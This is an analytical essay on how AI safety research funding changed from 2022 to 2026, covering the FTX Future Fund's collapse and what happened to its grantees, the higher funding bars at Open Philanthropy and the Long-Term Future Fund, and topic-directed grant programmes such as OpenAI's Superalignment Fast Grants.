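Korbinian Kettnaker had started a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge that October. The fund had awarded him $158,000 for fees and living costs but hadn't paid him yet. His college gave him until 31 January to find other money. He couldn't, and left on 1 February after asking the university to hold his place for the rest of the year. Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, reported his case and counted at least 20 researchers at leading universities with awards of more than $100,000 each.

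Grantees who had already received their money worried about having to return it. US bankruptcy law allows a failed company's administrators to demand back (*claw back*) certain payments from the 90 days before the filing, which in this case meant since mid-August. Another rule covers payments from up to two years before the filing if the company was defrauding its creditors, so earlier grants were also at risk. In February 2023 FTX asked everyone who had received its money to return it by the end of the month and threatened legal action against those who refused. A lawyer told Howcroft that about a dozen grantees with awards of $100,000 to $2 million had contacted him. None of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand by April, and many planned to wait.

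Some grantees thought they should return the money whatever the law required. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit doing theoretical alignment research, had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC promised to set aside the whole amount because it believed that FTX's customers or creditors had a moral claim to it. ARC had spent little of the money and had other supporters willing to fill the gap, and by 2024 it had returned the grant, minus legal and administrative costs. ARC said the decision would be harder for groups that had already spent the money on projects they wouldn't otherwise have started. *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* is a grantee's essay on what to do with $6,000 of unspent FTX money. Stanford University, which had received about $5.5 million from FTX-related entities, told Fortune (2023) that it would return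 all of it.

By its own account, Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, had spent or committed its FTX money before the bankruptcy, and it ran out of cash in early 2023. FTX's administrators later sued it for about $5 million that they had traced to payments from March 2022 onward.

The collapse affected FTX grantees in different ways. Kettnaker lost an income he was counting on, while ARC gave up money it could do without. Someone who had finished a three-month grant by August had so far lost only the chance of another. A study of topic changes would have to treat these cases separately, but the public list gives grant amounts without payment dates.

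### What the emergency funders replaced

Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) invited applications from Future Fund grantees whose work fell within its own long-term areas, including AI risk. Grantees could apply if the fund had not paid them, if they wanted to set aside and return money they had received, or if the collapse had affected them in some other way. Open Philanthropy promised to consider the value of continuity, but it did not guarantee funding, warned that a sizeable fraction of applications might fail, and declined to insure grantees against clawbacks.

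One applicant reported that the instructions on the emergency call's form were to attach what they had already sent to the Future Fund and not write anything new. Applicants therefore mostly couldn't rewrite their proposals to suit the new funder, as people who lose a grant normally can. The call could still change the mix of research by funding some projects over others.

It is unclear how much of the lost funding Open Philanthropy replaced. Open Philanthropy gave a total of $753,162 to help individual Future Fund grantees with career transitions. It also gave the University of Maryland $350,000 over three years, listed as part of the same emergency call, for Tom Goldstein's research on how neural networks generalise to cases unlike those in their training data. Together these come to about $1.1 million, or 3% of the $32 million estimate. The true share must be higher because the emergency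 programme's grants to organisations are listed elsewhere, although some of the career-transition money may have gone to people outside AI.

Open Philanthropy's *Cornell University AI safety research* records $342,645 for Levine's work on alignment and safety, less than a quarter of what the Future Fund had awarded. Open Philanthropy doesn't describe the grant as a replacement, and Levine may have received part of the original award. Levine, a theorist, continued his research with Open Philanthropy's money, but apparently on a smaller scale.

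Researchers could also seek money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It spent about $30 million on AI safety in 2023. Its grants that year included $341,000 for AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers and had received $250,000 from the Future Fund, and $325,000 for ARC's team that tested AI models.

### Ten grantees before and after

The ten grantees below include individuals and groups doing theoretical and experimental work. Each entry compares what the 2022 award was for with what the grantee was doing up to three years later.

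| Grantee | Award in 2022 | Later work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lionel Levine, Cornell | Alignment theory, $1.5 million | Alignment and safety research, with a smaller grant | Kept topic |
| Vanessa Kosoy, with ALTER | Learning-theoretic agenda, $200,000 | The same agenda | Kept topic |
| ARC | Support for the organisation, $1.25 million | Alignment theory; its model-testing team became the separate non-profit METR | Kept topic |
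| Tom Goldstein, Maryland | Not on the public list | How neural networks generalise | Probably kept topic |
| Gabriel Recchia | Models that find flaws in arguments, $380,000 | Collections of flawed solutions for testing how to supervise models | Kept topic |
| Ought | Elicit, $5 million | Elicit, as a separate company from 2023 | Kept topic |
| Anca Dragan, Berkeley | Learning what people value, $800,000 | Leading AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind | Kept field, changed employer |
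| Thomas Kwa | Three months of AI safety research, $37,500 | Conceptual work at MIRI, then interpretability, then METR | Switched |
| Aaron Scher | A summer of alignment research, $28,500 | AI governance at MIRI | Left technical research |
| Korbinian Kettnaker | Doctorate, $158,000 | Interrupted his studies in February 2023 | Left |

Seven kept their topic or something close to it, one switched and two left. This favours the evidence account less than it first appears to. Levine, Kosoy and ARC all kept working on alignment theory or something near it after the fund disappeared, even though jobs and grants for experimental work were becoming much easier to find. But all three had other means of support. Levine was a professor, ARC had donors ready to fund it, and ALTER had other projects and funders. Their cases show that theorists with other support need not turn to experiments when one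 funder fails, but not that an unpaid theorist would carry on.

Kwa looks like the opposite case, since he moved from conceptual work at MIRI to experiments on language models after the collapse. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept and Kwa, 2023) dates his time at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023, full-time until March and part-time afterwards. He had therefore joined two months before FTX failed, and his three-month grant had probably run out by then. In *Thomas Kwa*, he describes what came next as "various empirical alignment projects" with the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, followed by METR, which measures what AI models can do. *Thomas Kwa*, his page at the research non-profit FAR AI, lists publications from that period, including a set of small language models with known internal workings, made for checking interpretability methods, and a paper on when a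 common way of training language models from human feedback goes wrong.

Kwa had a salary for conceptual research when he began to move away from it, though the dates alone would probably suggest that the collapse pushed him into prosaic work. In a reply posted under *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, a defender of conceptual work conceded that it made sense for him to focus on concrete problems if conceptual ones hadn't seemed useful to him. If that was his reason, he changed his mind about the research, although it is hard to rule out that he hoped for better prospects elsewhere. According to METR, he did his interpretability research through MATS, so a training programme for newcomers helped him make the change.

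The two departures also have different explanations. Kettnaker left because he couldn't pay his fees, and his subject was related to alignment but not part of it. Scher's grant covered one summer, well before the bankruptcy, and his later work on how countries could verify an agreement to limit AI is still meant to reduce the same risks. Many people moved from technical research to governance in those years without losing any funding.

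### How far to trust the ten

The ten are not a random sample. They have public careers, so it's possible to find out what they did next. The students who got $10,000 for a summer are mostly anonymous, and someone who gave up on alignment and took a software job would leave little trace. The same survivor effect probably makes it look as if more grantees kept their topics than actually did. Professors and established organisations are also over-represented, and the studies of American laboratories suggest they are the least likely to be driven out by a gap in funding.

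The numbers are also small. Of the eight people who stayed in technical research, one switched topic. Even if the eight were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 53%. The categories are loose too. A stricter reader might count Dragan's move to a company as a change of agenda and classify Goldstein as unknown, because there is no public description of his original award.

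The biggest weakness of this evidence is that hardly any of these people clearly lost their livelihood, though Kettnaker did. ARC chose to return its money, and it is unclear how much the fund had already paid most of the others. What FTX grantees did later therefore mainly shows what alignment researchers were doing in 2023 and 2024. Isolating the effect of the collapse would require knowing who had depended on payments that never came. FTX's administrators must have records of the payments, and someone could match them with the list of awards to rank grantees by how much they lost. If those who lost more also changed topic more, that would be much better evidence than ten life stories.

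### Unexpected timing, poor isolation

The collapse makes a good natural experiment because it was a surprise. It shocked even the fund's own staff, and a grantee who had planned to stop working on theory in November 2022 would not have known to withdraw the money first.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, nineteen days after the bankruptcy, which makes the effect of the funding collapse hard to isolate. A comparison group solves this problem only if both groups would have reacted to ChatGPT in the same way. A researcher with two years of salary left could read about ChatGPT and carry on, but one who had just lost a grant had to decide what to do next in the weeks when language models were the most exciting thing in the field. That researcher might have turned to experiments on language models only because the lost grant reopened the decision and the new evidence then settled it. Difference-in-differences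 would attribute this combined effect to the lost funding.

Funding was also getting tighter for researchers without FTX grants. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook, and shares in its parent company, Meta, had fallen by more than two-thirds since September 2021. After the collapse, Open Philanthropy announced that it would raise its *funding bar*, the quality a proposal must reach to be funded. Its *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* also cites the growth of the field and of Open Philanthropy's own spending as reasons. Open Philanthropy's grantees, the natural comparison group for FTX grantees, therefore had reason to expect less money too, so comparing the two groups would understate the effect of a loss.

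The collapse affected even people without grants. The Future Fund had announced a prize competition, worth up to $1.5 million, for arguments that would change its views about the future of AI. When FTX failed, one entrant who had done a couple of weeks of research and planned five more asked publicly whether anyone would take over the prizes. Open Philanthropy announced its own contest for 2023. The entrant's case shows that the Future Fund was influencing what unfunded people spent their time on, so they too are an awkward comparison group.

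The rescue also introduced a selection effect, because Open Philanthropy chose the projects it thought most cost-effective, and people with strong projects had better reasons to continue anyway. Even if grantees who got emergency money mostly kept their topics while the others mostly changed theirs, the money may not have made the difference. AI Safety Camp, a volunteer-heavy training programme with a $290,000 award on the public list, went on running projects after the collapse. What its participants chose to study without much funding is a more useful comparison than any the rescue provides.

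Besides losing income, grantees learned that their funder had probably stolen the money. Some felt obliged to return it or became unsure about the movement that had brought them into the field. In the data, a person who left alignment in 2023 for these reasons would look the same as one who left because they needed income.

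## The higher funding bar of 2023

After the FTX Future Fund collapsed, its grantees took their proposals to the remaining funders, who raised their standards for all applicants. A higher bar can drive people out of the field, and can also change what they work on if proposals on some topics clear it more easily.

In November 2022 Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in its *longtermist* programmes, which concerned humanity's long-term future. These programmes worked on risks from advanced AI and pandemics, and on growing effective altruism. Staff still assessed urgent requests, especially small ones, that seemed likely to pass any future bar. The pause lasted until about the end of December.

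### How Open Philanthropy set the new bar

Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, described the method, which he called messy and pragmatic. Each team's head ranked the team's grants from the previous 18 months. Karnofsky merged these rankings into one list, mostly deferring to the team heads, and added a number of grants from FTX-linked funders. One grant was supposed to rank above another if Open Philanthropy would choose it when it could make only one of the two. Rankers relied on rough estimates of impact and on intuition. They could also split a grant, so that an organisation's first $1 million might rank far above its second.

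Staff separately calculated how much Open Philanthropy could afford to spend each year. If investments earn 5% a year after inflation, spending about 8% of the starting capital each year uses it up in 20 years, and spending about 5.5% uses it up in 50. Longtermist work had received about 30% of all Open Philanthropy's money until then, and staff assumed it would get 30% to 50% in the future.

They then divided the list into tiers, with the best grants in tier 1, and added up what it would have cost to fund everything down to each tier. After comparing several cut-offs, and with "a heavy dose of intuition", they agreed to fund everything in tier 4 or better. Tier 5 grants would get money only under certain conditions, such as taking little time to investigate.

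About 40% of the money Open Philanthropy granted in those 18 months would have reached tier 4, and about 70% would have reached tier 5. Karnofsky thought 55% was a reasonable estimate of the share that would have passed the new bar. These percentages are a poor guide to a small applicant's chances, because they measure dollars rather than numbers of grants. Haydn Belfield, a reader who tried to reconstruct the list, found 142 grants worth about $235 million, and the ten largest made up more than half of that. One grant of $38.9 million to a policy research centre accounted for 17% of the total. Another reader asked for separate figures for individuals and organisations, but Karnofsky's percentages don't separate the two.

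Karnofsky expected total longtermist spending to stay level or rise, because more good proposals now lacked other funding. Some readers asked why Open Philanthropy was planning for 20 to 50 years when many people expected very powerful AI much sooner. He replied that money might be more useful in a "crunch time" shortly before such AI arrived, when it would be clearer what to do. The 2023 shortage therefore resulted partly from a decision about when to spend.

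### Applicants had to guess

Open Philanthropy never published the tier list. Staff judged new proposals by comparing them with particular tier 4 grants, but applicants didn't know which ones. According to Peter Wildeford, who ran the research group Rethink Priorities, even grantees did not learn which tier their own grants were in. He and the head of Lightcone were happy for Open Philanthropy to publish the tiers of their grants. Others worried that people would treat a grant's tier as a judgement of the whole organisation.

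One reader, who worked with a charity incubator, said the secrecy made the incubator more hesitant to start projects that would need longtermist money, and that it was easier to plan for funders such as GiveWell, a charity evaluator that publishes its reasoning. Another reader answered that applicants could look at the grants Open Philanthropy had already announced, but conceded that for a year or so these would be a poor guide to the new bar.

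In Sweden, scientists moved toward a topic after the funder named it in a call for proposals. Open Philanthropy raised its bar without naming a topic, so applicants had nothing as definite to move toward. They could copy what had recently won money, follow rumours, or give up. Karnofsky seems to have feared that people would give up. He noted that strong applicants sometimes underestimated their chances, and he urged people to apply anyway.

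### The Long-Term Future Fund runs short

The Long-Term Future Fund mattered more to individual researchers, and it was short of money for most of 2023. Applications rose from about 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023, while donations fell. Zhang and Parikh (2023), in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, attributed the fall in donations to the FTX crash, which had left other organisations competing for the same donors, and to the drop in technology shares and cryptocurrencies. By July the fund had just under $1 million in reserve, about a month's spending.

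The fund's managers score each application from −5 to +5 and approve it if the average passes a threshold. In *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023), Zhang and Parikh give the threshold as 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 until July 2023 and 2.9 after that. The first increase would have ruled out 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier in 2022. In mid-2023 the managers also put on hold about 40% of the proposals that had passed. One person who applied at the end of April had heard nothing four months later, despite sending two emails.

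Zhang described a typical applicant near the funding bar as a recent graduate of a leading university who wants 6 to 12 months' pay for a project that a well-known mentor likes but the fund's managers find unexciting. The fund would have narrowly accepted this person before November 2022 and narrowly rejected them afterwards. The higher bar therefore mainly affected newcomers, whose choice of topic is probably the easiest for money to influence.

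| Long-Term Future Fund | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants paid per month | 20 | 13 |
| Money paid per month | $760,000 | $490,000 |
| Applications accepted | 37% | 19% |

The later figures come from *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024). The average grant stayed at about $38,000, so the fund saved money by paying fewer people.

The fund also depended on Open Philanthropy, which had provided 40% to 45% of its money in 2022. In August 2023 Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grants with a six-month promise to add $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million. Both sides wanted the fund to become more independent. Zhang and Parikh hoped to spend $6.2 million in those six months but expected donations of only $700,000, or $2.1 million with matching. Open Philanthropy said in the EA Funds announcement that the match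 was not a strong endorsement of the fund, and that the money would probably have gone to its own longtermist grants otherwise. A researcher who had never applied to Open Philanthropy could thus lose a grant because of Open Philanthropy's spending decisions.

The worst of the shortage was brief. By mid-September the Long-Term Future Fund had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with matching, and by March 2024 its funding bar had returned to roughly its early 2023 level. The fund has since decided to close, partly because other grantmakers now run large programmes for technical AI safety and career changes.

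### Money or grantmakers' time

In July 2023 Wentworth wrote on LessWrong that alignment grantmaking had recently become limited by funds. For years grantmakers had told him that they could pay for every project they found promising and still have money left over, but within a month or two this had reversed. He was relaying private conversations and didn't know whether the change would last. He was living on a $180,000 grant that the Long-Term Future Fund had awarded him the previous September.

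Several replies supported him. One applicant reported that a new funding round, Lightspeed Grants, planned to give out $5 million and had received 600 applications that together asked for about $150 million. It is unclear how many of those applications deserved money. Another reader, who had asked Open Philanthropy staff at a conference, gave a different explanation, that Open Philanthropy had too few qualified people to assess AI safety grants. Someone objected that a funder with money to spare would have no reason to raise its bar.

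Each side was probably right about a different funder. The Long-Term Future Fund had approved proposals it couldn't pay for, while Open Philanthropy had billions of dollars and very few people to assess technical work. Asya Bergal, who worked for both, wrote in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* that Ajeya Cotra was the only person at Open Philanthropy working full-time on technical AI safety grants. Open Philanthropy had no open application for such research at the time, and Bergal estimated that only about 10% of the fund's better applicants had also applied there. The fund made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff.

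Scarce reviewing time puts individuals at a disadvantage. One reader, replying to Wentworth, put the median AI safety grant in 2022 at $239,000 at Open Philanthropy and $19,000 at the Long-Term Future Fund. The reader argued that an established organisation might get $1 million more easily than an individual would get $10,000, since the two requests take similar work to assess. Another reader thought being known to grantmakers mattered more than being an organisation.

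Either version could favour experiments even if no grantmaker preferred them. Few organisations do agent foundations, so a theorist is more likely to be a lone applicant asking for a small sum. A funder that is short of reviewers and makes a few large grants will tend to pass over such applicants.

Wentworth did not want governments to fill the gap. He argued that the typical researcher in a field decides which work gets attention, so large amounts of public money would attract people doing useless projects, who would then set the standards for everyone else. A critic countered that French mathematics has many permanent public posts and a large share of Fields Medals. Wentworth's worry was specific to alignment, where he thinks the most dangerous problems give researchers the least feedback on whether they are making progress. If he is right, more money would not necessarily help theory.

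One independent researcher concluded from the thread that he should stop looking for funding and treat his unpaid experiments on the inner workings of AI models as a volunteer project for at least six months.

### Theory and experiments under the higher bar

The Long-Term Future Fund's public list gives the purpose, amount and month of each grant up to April 2023. The table uses this list for a rough count, by topic, of grants to individuals and small teams for technical research or study. Theory covers grants described as mathematical or conceptual work, such as embedded agency or natural abstraction. Machine learning covers interpretability and other research on neural networks. The count leaves out training programmes, events and the many grants described only as "AI safety research" or similar.

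| | January to October 2022 | November 2022 to April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory grants | 11 | 13 |
| Machine-learning grants | 26 | 19 |
| Theory's share of grants | 30% | 41% |
| Theory's share of money | 34% | 26% |
| Median theory grant | $47,000 | $24,000 |
| Median machine-learning grant | $30,000 | $16,000 |

Theory's share of the number of grants did not fall. Its apparent rise is no larger than the standard error of about 12 percentage points, and it depends on how one classifies grants with vague descriptions. If four borderline grants from the first period are counted as theory and two from the second are not, the share is 37% in both periods.

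A few awards explain why theory's share of the money fell. Wentworth's $180,000 was nearly a third of the earlier theory total. In the second period the fund gave $195,000 to a new interpretability organisation and two grants totalling $335,000 to Alexander Turner and his team. Turner studies how trained networks come to pursue goals. The typical grant of either kind was about half as large as before.

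The managers' explanations don't suggest that they were screening out theory. Oliver Habryka, who assessed Turner's latest grant, disagreed with the direction of his research but rated his grants among the fund's best because he thought the work was good. Habryka also approved $100,000 for Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, though he had barely engaged with the mathematics and was relying on references. The grant covered half of her stipend, and MIRI paid the other half. The Future Fund had previously supported Kosoy, and within months of its collapse these two other sources were supporting the same agenda.

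Some proposals that missed the higher bar were theoretical and others were experimental. To show donors what extra money would buy, Zhang and Parikh blended real applications into fictional ones. One fictional applicant, a computer scientist, wanted $85,000 to move into agent foundations, and the proposal would pass only at the old threshold. The applicant had little to show for an earlier grant to study machine-learning safety, so the proposal's failure to meet the higher bar need not reflect a penalty for theory. Another proposal at the same level would pay for people to judge different ways of training language models. In late 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund listed promising proposals it had turned down, including $25,000 to continue work on a language model that plays chess. It had given the same sum in May 2022 for what looks like the same project.

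Experimental work dominated Open Philanthropy's alignment funding before the bar rose. Three of the ten largest grants in Belfield's list, totaling about $35 million, were for technical alignment research. Two went to Redwood Research, which runs experiments on language models, and the third paid for projects on deep-learning systems. Without the tier list, outsiders can't tell whether the new bar shifted funding further toward experiments, although Open Philanthropy later invited proposals on particular experimental topics.

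### The funder's choice and the researcher's

The mix of grants depends on both who applies and whom the funder accepts. In an invented example, 30 theorists and 70 experimenters apply to a fund that accepts 40% of each, so theory gets 12 of the 40 grants. A year later, 20 theorists and 140 experimenters apply, and the fund accepts 30% of the theorists and 10% of the experimenters, so theory gets 6 of the 20 grants. Theory's share is 30% in both years, even though researchers have moved toward experiments and the fund has started to favor theory.

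Something like this may have happened at the Long-Term Future Fund. Zhang and colleagues report that the fund became stricter about *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of the computations inside a trained network. Its managers thought other funders and employers now supported this work well enough, and they wanted to encourage other technical agendas. Funders that try to fill gaps this way counteract research fashions, which the incentive account overlooks by assuming that all funders favor the same work.

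At the same time, many new applicants were coming from machine learning for reasons that had little to do with grants. Habryka attributed part of the shortage to MATS participants who wanted money to continue projects they had begun there with a mentor. Two people who replied to Wentworth had left Waymo and Amazon during layoffs, and the one from Waymo had taken up mechanistic interpretability, which is easier for a software engineer to enter than agent foundations. The fund has not published acceptance rates by topic, so the public list can't be used to separate these changes in who applied from changes in what the managers wanted.

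Another weakness of the list is that applicants usually wrote the descriptions themselves, as Zhang and colleagues note. An applicant seeking money for the same research could describe it differently in 2023. Zhang and Parikh asked applicants not to tailor their proposals to the examples and said that doing so wouldn't improve their chances.

The fund's private scores could provide a better test. A proposal that scored 2.2 would have been funded in October 2022 but rejected in early 2023, because the threshold had moved for reasons unrelated to the proposal. Someone with access to the records could compare what applicants with similar scores from the two periods were working on two years later. As in the study proposed for the Future Fund, the comparison would include only people who had applied, and the managers say their scores are most precise near the threshold.

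The test would still have problems. The second set of applicants, unlike the first, made their choices around the time GPT-4 came out in March 2023. The sample would also be small. If 28% of the 164 public grants from January to October 2022 fell between the old and new thresholds, that is about 45 people, many of whom were working on governance, biology or community projects.

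## Grants tied to particular topics, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, while the remaining funders were becoming more selective, new money began to arrive for topics that funders had chosen. Unlike the FTX collapse, this shock added funding. If researchers follow money, a large grant competition on one topic should draw people away from others. But some winners already work on the topic, and others are newcomers with no agenda to give up. A list of grants doesn't show which winners switched topics, so the useful evidence is what they worked on before.

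### OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

In December 2023 OpenAI's Superalignment team, formed that July, offered outside researchers $10 million in grants for work on aligning AI systems more capable than people. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was a partner. According to a comment under *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, at least half the money came from his philanthropy. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, 2023), a talk about the team's first paper, had mentioned more than $2 million in prizes, but the team moved that money into the grants.

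OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* lists three main directions. *Weak-to-strong generalization* concerns how a capable model behaves after learning from a less capable supervisor, as would happen if people trained a superhuman model. The other two are interpretability and *scalable oversight*, which uses AI systems to help people judge the output of other AI systems. OpenAI also welcomed work on honesty, robustness and model testing.

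OpenAI said it was offering the grants because the common way to align models, having people rate their answers, stops working when people can't tell good answers from bad ones. If a superhuman model wrote a million lines of complicated code, nobody could reliably check that the code was safe to run. OpenAI thought superhuman models could arrive within ten years. The team also wanted help with its own agenda. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization*, which announced the team's first paper, presented the grants and some free code as ways to start more research in the area.

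OpenAI's grants ranged from $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half of it for computing and research costs. Applicants did not need experience in alignment research. Recipients had to send OpenAI a short email every quarter and publish their results. Because the terms were so loose, OpenAI could steer research mainly by choosing whom to fund.

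The Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago's *Research Highlight* reports that 50 of 2,700 applicants won grants, or fewer than 2%. There were several times more applicants than full-time researchers in the field, so most must have come from outside it or been students on its fringe. The grants clearly attracted newcomers' attention, whether or not newcomers won them.

One award went to Zhiyuan Li, a theorist at TTIC, and Sanjeev Arora of Princeton University. Li already studied why very large neural networks generalise as well as they do. OpenAI had found that a GPT-4 model trained on the answers of a much weaker model usually outperformed the weaker model, though simple training did not bring out its full ability. Li and Arora aimed to explain this mathematically and to design better training methods, applying much of their existing mathematics to a new topic. The award shows that a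 funder of prosaic work can pay for theorems, provided they are about the kind of network companies already build.

Chien-Ju Ho, a computer scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, received $133,000 to study when weak human supervision can improve a strong model. WashU's *OpenAI awards grant to improve machine learning models* explains the idea with chess. A weak player may learn more from someone slightly better than from a world champion, whose games reach positions the weak player will rarely face.

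The rejected applicants may matter more than the winners. If they moved toward the topic, as rejected applicants did in Sweden, 98% of the people who moved did so without OpenAI's money. The effect was probably weaker than in Sweden, though, because OpenAI asked for short applications, and applicants learn less from writing a short application.

### After the team closed

Li and Arora won their grant in April 2024. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May, after both its leaders had left (The Next Web, *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*). OpenAI had planned to put the winners in an online group with its own researchers and to arrange office hours, and it had hoped to continue the student fellowship beyond the first year. Dissolving the team therefore put the mentoring and the fellowship's renewal in doubt. OpenAI launched another safety fellowship for outsiders in 2026.

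Little is known about what the 50 winners did next, because the only public evidence is scattered announcements by their universities. Other funding was available for work on the topic. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, had $12 million from Open Philanthropy to give to other researchers. Its *Grantmaking* page lists a project by Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley that uses weak-to-strong generalization to explain the decisions of superhuman chess and Go programs. But FAR.AI considered only researchers whom established experts had nominated, so a student on a first alignment project might not have qualified.

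The team's closure is a poor test of what grantees do when the money for a topic disappears, because funders elsewhere still wanted the research.

### Paying for benchmarks

Open Philanthropy opened a larger competition in November 2023 for benchmarks that measure what AI agents can do. An agent here is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, that let it carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Grants were to pay $300,000 to $3 million over six months to two years. Open Philanthropy closed the competition in July 2024 after spending $25 million. It spent $2 million on a companion call for other kinds of evidence, *RFP on studying and forecasting the real-world impacts of systems*, before closing it.

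Open Philanthropy wanted better benchmarks for AI agents because experts disagreed about how much agents would change. Some expected them to outperform human professionals at almost everything within five to twenty years, while others expected a modest effect on a few industries. Most existing benchmarks consisted of self-contained questions, so high scores on them didn't settle the disagreement. Open Philanthropy wanted tasks from real professions, the hardest of which would take a human expert several hours. Sceptics would have to take high scores on such tasks seriously, and low scores would somewhat reassure the experts who were worried. Open Philanthropy considered whether better benchmarks might speed up the development of dangerous AI, and decided that the benefits were greater.

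The rules excluded projects that measured a model's alignment, values, or resistance to attempts to trick it into misbehaving, so alignment researchers who wanted this funding had to propose other work.

Some of the winners were already building agents. *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* discusses two of them. Karthik Narasimhan at Princeton received about $1.05 million for a software engineering benchmark, and Graham Neubig at Carnegie Mellon University received about $550,000 for a benchmark of tasks done by software engineers, managers and accountants. Neubig had co-founded a company that makes a coding agent. The post raises the concern that safety money might help make agents more capable. Neither professor had to change his research much, which matters for the question of motives. A third award, of about $1.05 million, went to a group that Open Philanthropy had funded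 the previous September, according to Open Philanthropy's *Algorithmic Research Group Language Model Capabilities Benchmarking* (2024).

One reader of the post thought well-known academics might make safety research more attractive to others. This reader believed the two university grants would be worth the money if they brought in ten new people within a year, but probably not if they brought in one. With ten people, the grants would cost about $160,000 per person, close to the cost of a Superalignment fellowship.

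### The October 2024 count

In October 2024 a LessWrong contributor sorted that year's awards in Open Philanthropy's public grants database by topic. By their count, technical AI safety received $28 million, of which about $19 million (68%) was for evaluations and benchmarking.

The benchmark competition could account for nearly all of the $19 million. Its grants totaled $25 million by July, though some may date from 2023 or may have reached the database too late to count. The total also depends on definitions and timing, since a later estimate of Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending for 2024 was $63.6 million. The 68% therefore mostly reflects one decision to fund many benchmarks at once. It is weak evidence about whether alignment researchers were changing topic, because the benchmark money was not for alignment research and some of it went to people outside the field.

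### Good Ventures withdraws from some areas

Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money. In 2024 it stopped funding several areas, including the rationality community around LessWrong, right-leaning think tanks, outreach to high-school pupils and research on whether AI systems might be sentient. Alignment theory was not one of them, but a 2024 grant recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund reported that most agent-foundations work fell below Open Philanthropy's funding bar.

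The result was much the same for a theorist looking for a salary. The recommender estimated that groups without access to Good Ventures could compete for only about a quarter of philanthropic money for AI safety, and that they faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round. The fund gave away more than $19 million, above the $5 million to $15 million it had planned, but still left funding gaps. The shortage also affected theorists indirectly, because one of the groups short of money was Lightcone, which runs the Alignment Forum, where much of their work appears.

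Lightcone lost its donor because the donor stopped funding a whole area. A theorist whose work fell below the funding bar went without money and also learned that the funder had judged the research not worth funding. That judgment alone might lead the theorist to drop the agenda.

### Twenty-one topics, eight of them starred

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. Its *Request for Proposals* describes 21 research areas and stars eight favourites, such as finding inputs that make a model misbehave and testing whether a model only pretends to be aligned during training. It puts daggers on three areas where proposals must meet a high bar: new kinds of model that are easier to understand, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. Open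 Philanthropy asked applicants with more than one idea to avoid the daggered areas and ideally choose a starred one.

Grants tied to particular topics are about the most open way to steer research, and they affect researchers without a strong preference between projects. Someone equally interested in a conceptual question and an experiment had a clear reason to propose the experiment.

Agent foundations has no entry of its own in Open Philanthropy's list. The nearest entries are conceptual work and new approaches, both marked with daggers to indicate a high bar. Open Philanthropy wrote that present approaches might well all fail for superintelligent systems, and that trusting such systems seemed to require a more principled theory of how they behave. A high bar can mean that a funder doubts most proposals on a topic, or its own ability to judge them. Open Philanthropy acknowledged the second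 problem, describing its list as "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". Theory closer to existing models did better. One starred area was estimating the probability of very rare bad behaviour from a model's internal workings. ARC, the theory group that returned its FTX money, had already taken up that problem.

Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for its choices. Agents might do most knowledge work within a few years, so it wanted methods for keeping near-human systems under control. It also wanted methods that would still work once AI became much more capable than people, because many current methods depend on the AI being unable to outwit its supervisors.

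Both reasons rest on evidence about language models, which makes it harder to choose between the evidence account and the incentive account. A theorist might switch to a starred topic only to win a grant, but the grantmakers chose that topic based on their reading of the evidence. From outside, the field would look as if the evidence had persuaded everyone. The two accounts would look different only if the grantmakers were wrong. Researchers who had judged the evidence for themselves might then notice the mistake, while those who switched for the grant would have less reason to look for it.

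The competition invited newcomers and people from other subjects, and a first application took only 300 words. Among the winners was Shi Feng, whose laboratory had already shown that models trained on human ratings can learn to produce wrong answers that look right. George Washington University's *New Research Aims to Curb Deception in AI Systems* (2026) reports an award of $820,000 for his laboratory and $680,000 for Kianté Brantley, a specialist in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) at Harvard. The award paid Feng to continue existing work, but Brantley may have come from a neighbouring subject, in which case his move would owe as much to Feng's project as to the funder.

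### Who pays in 2026

The technical safety team at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. In May 2026, one of Coefficient Giving's grantmakers wrote in a recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that grants for all its AI work that year were expected to total about $1 billion from Good Ventures alone.

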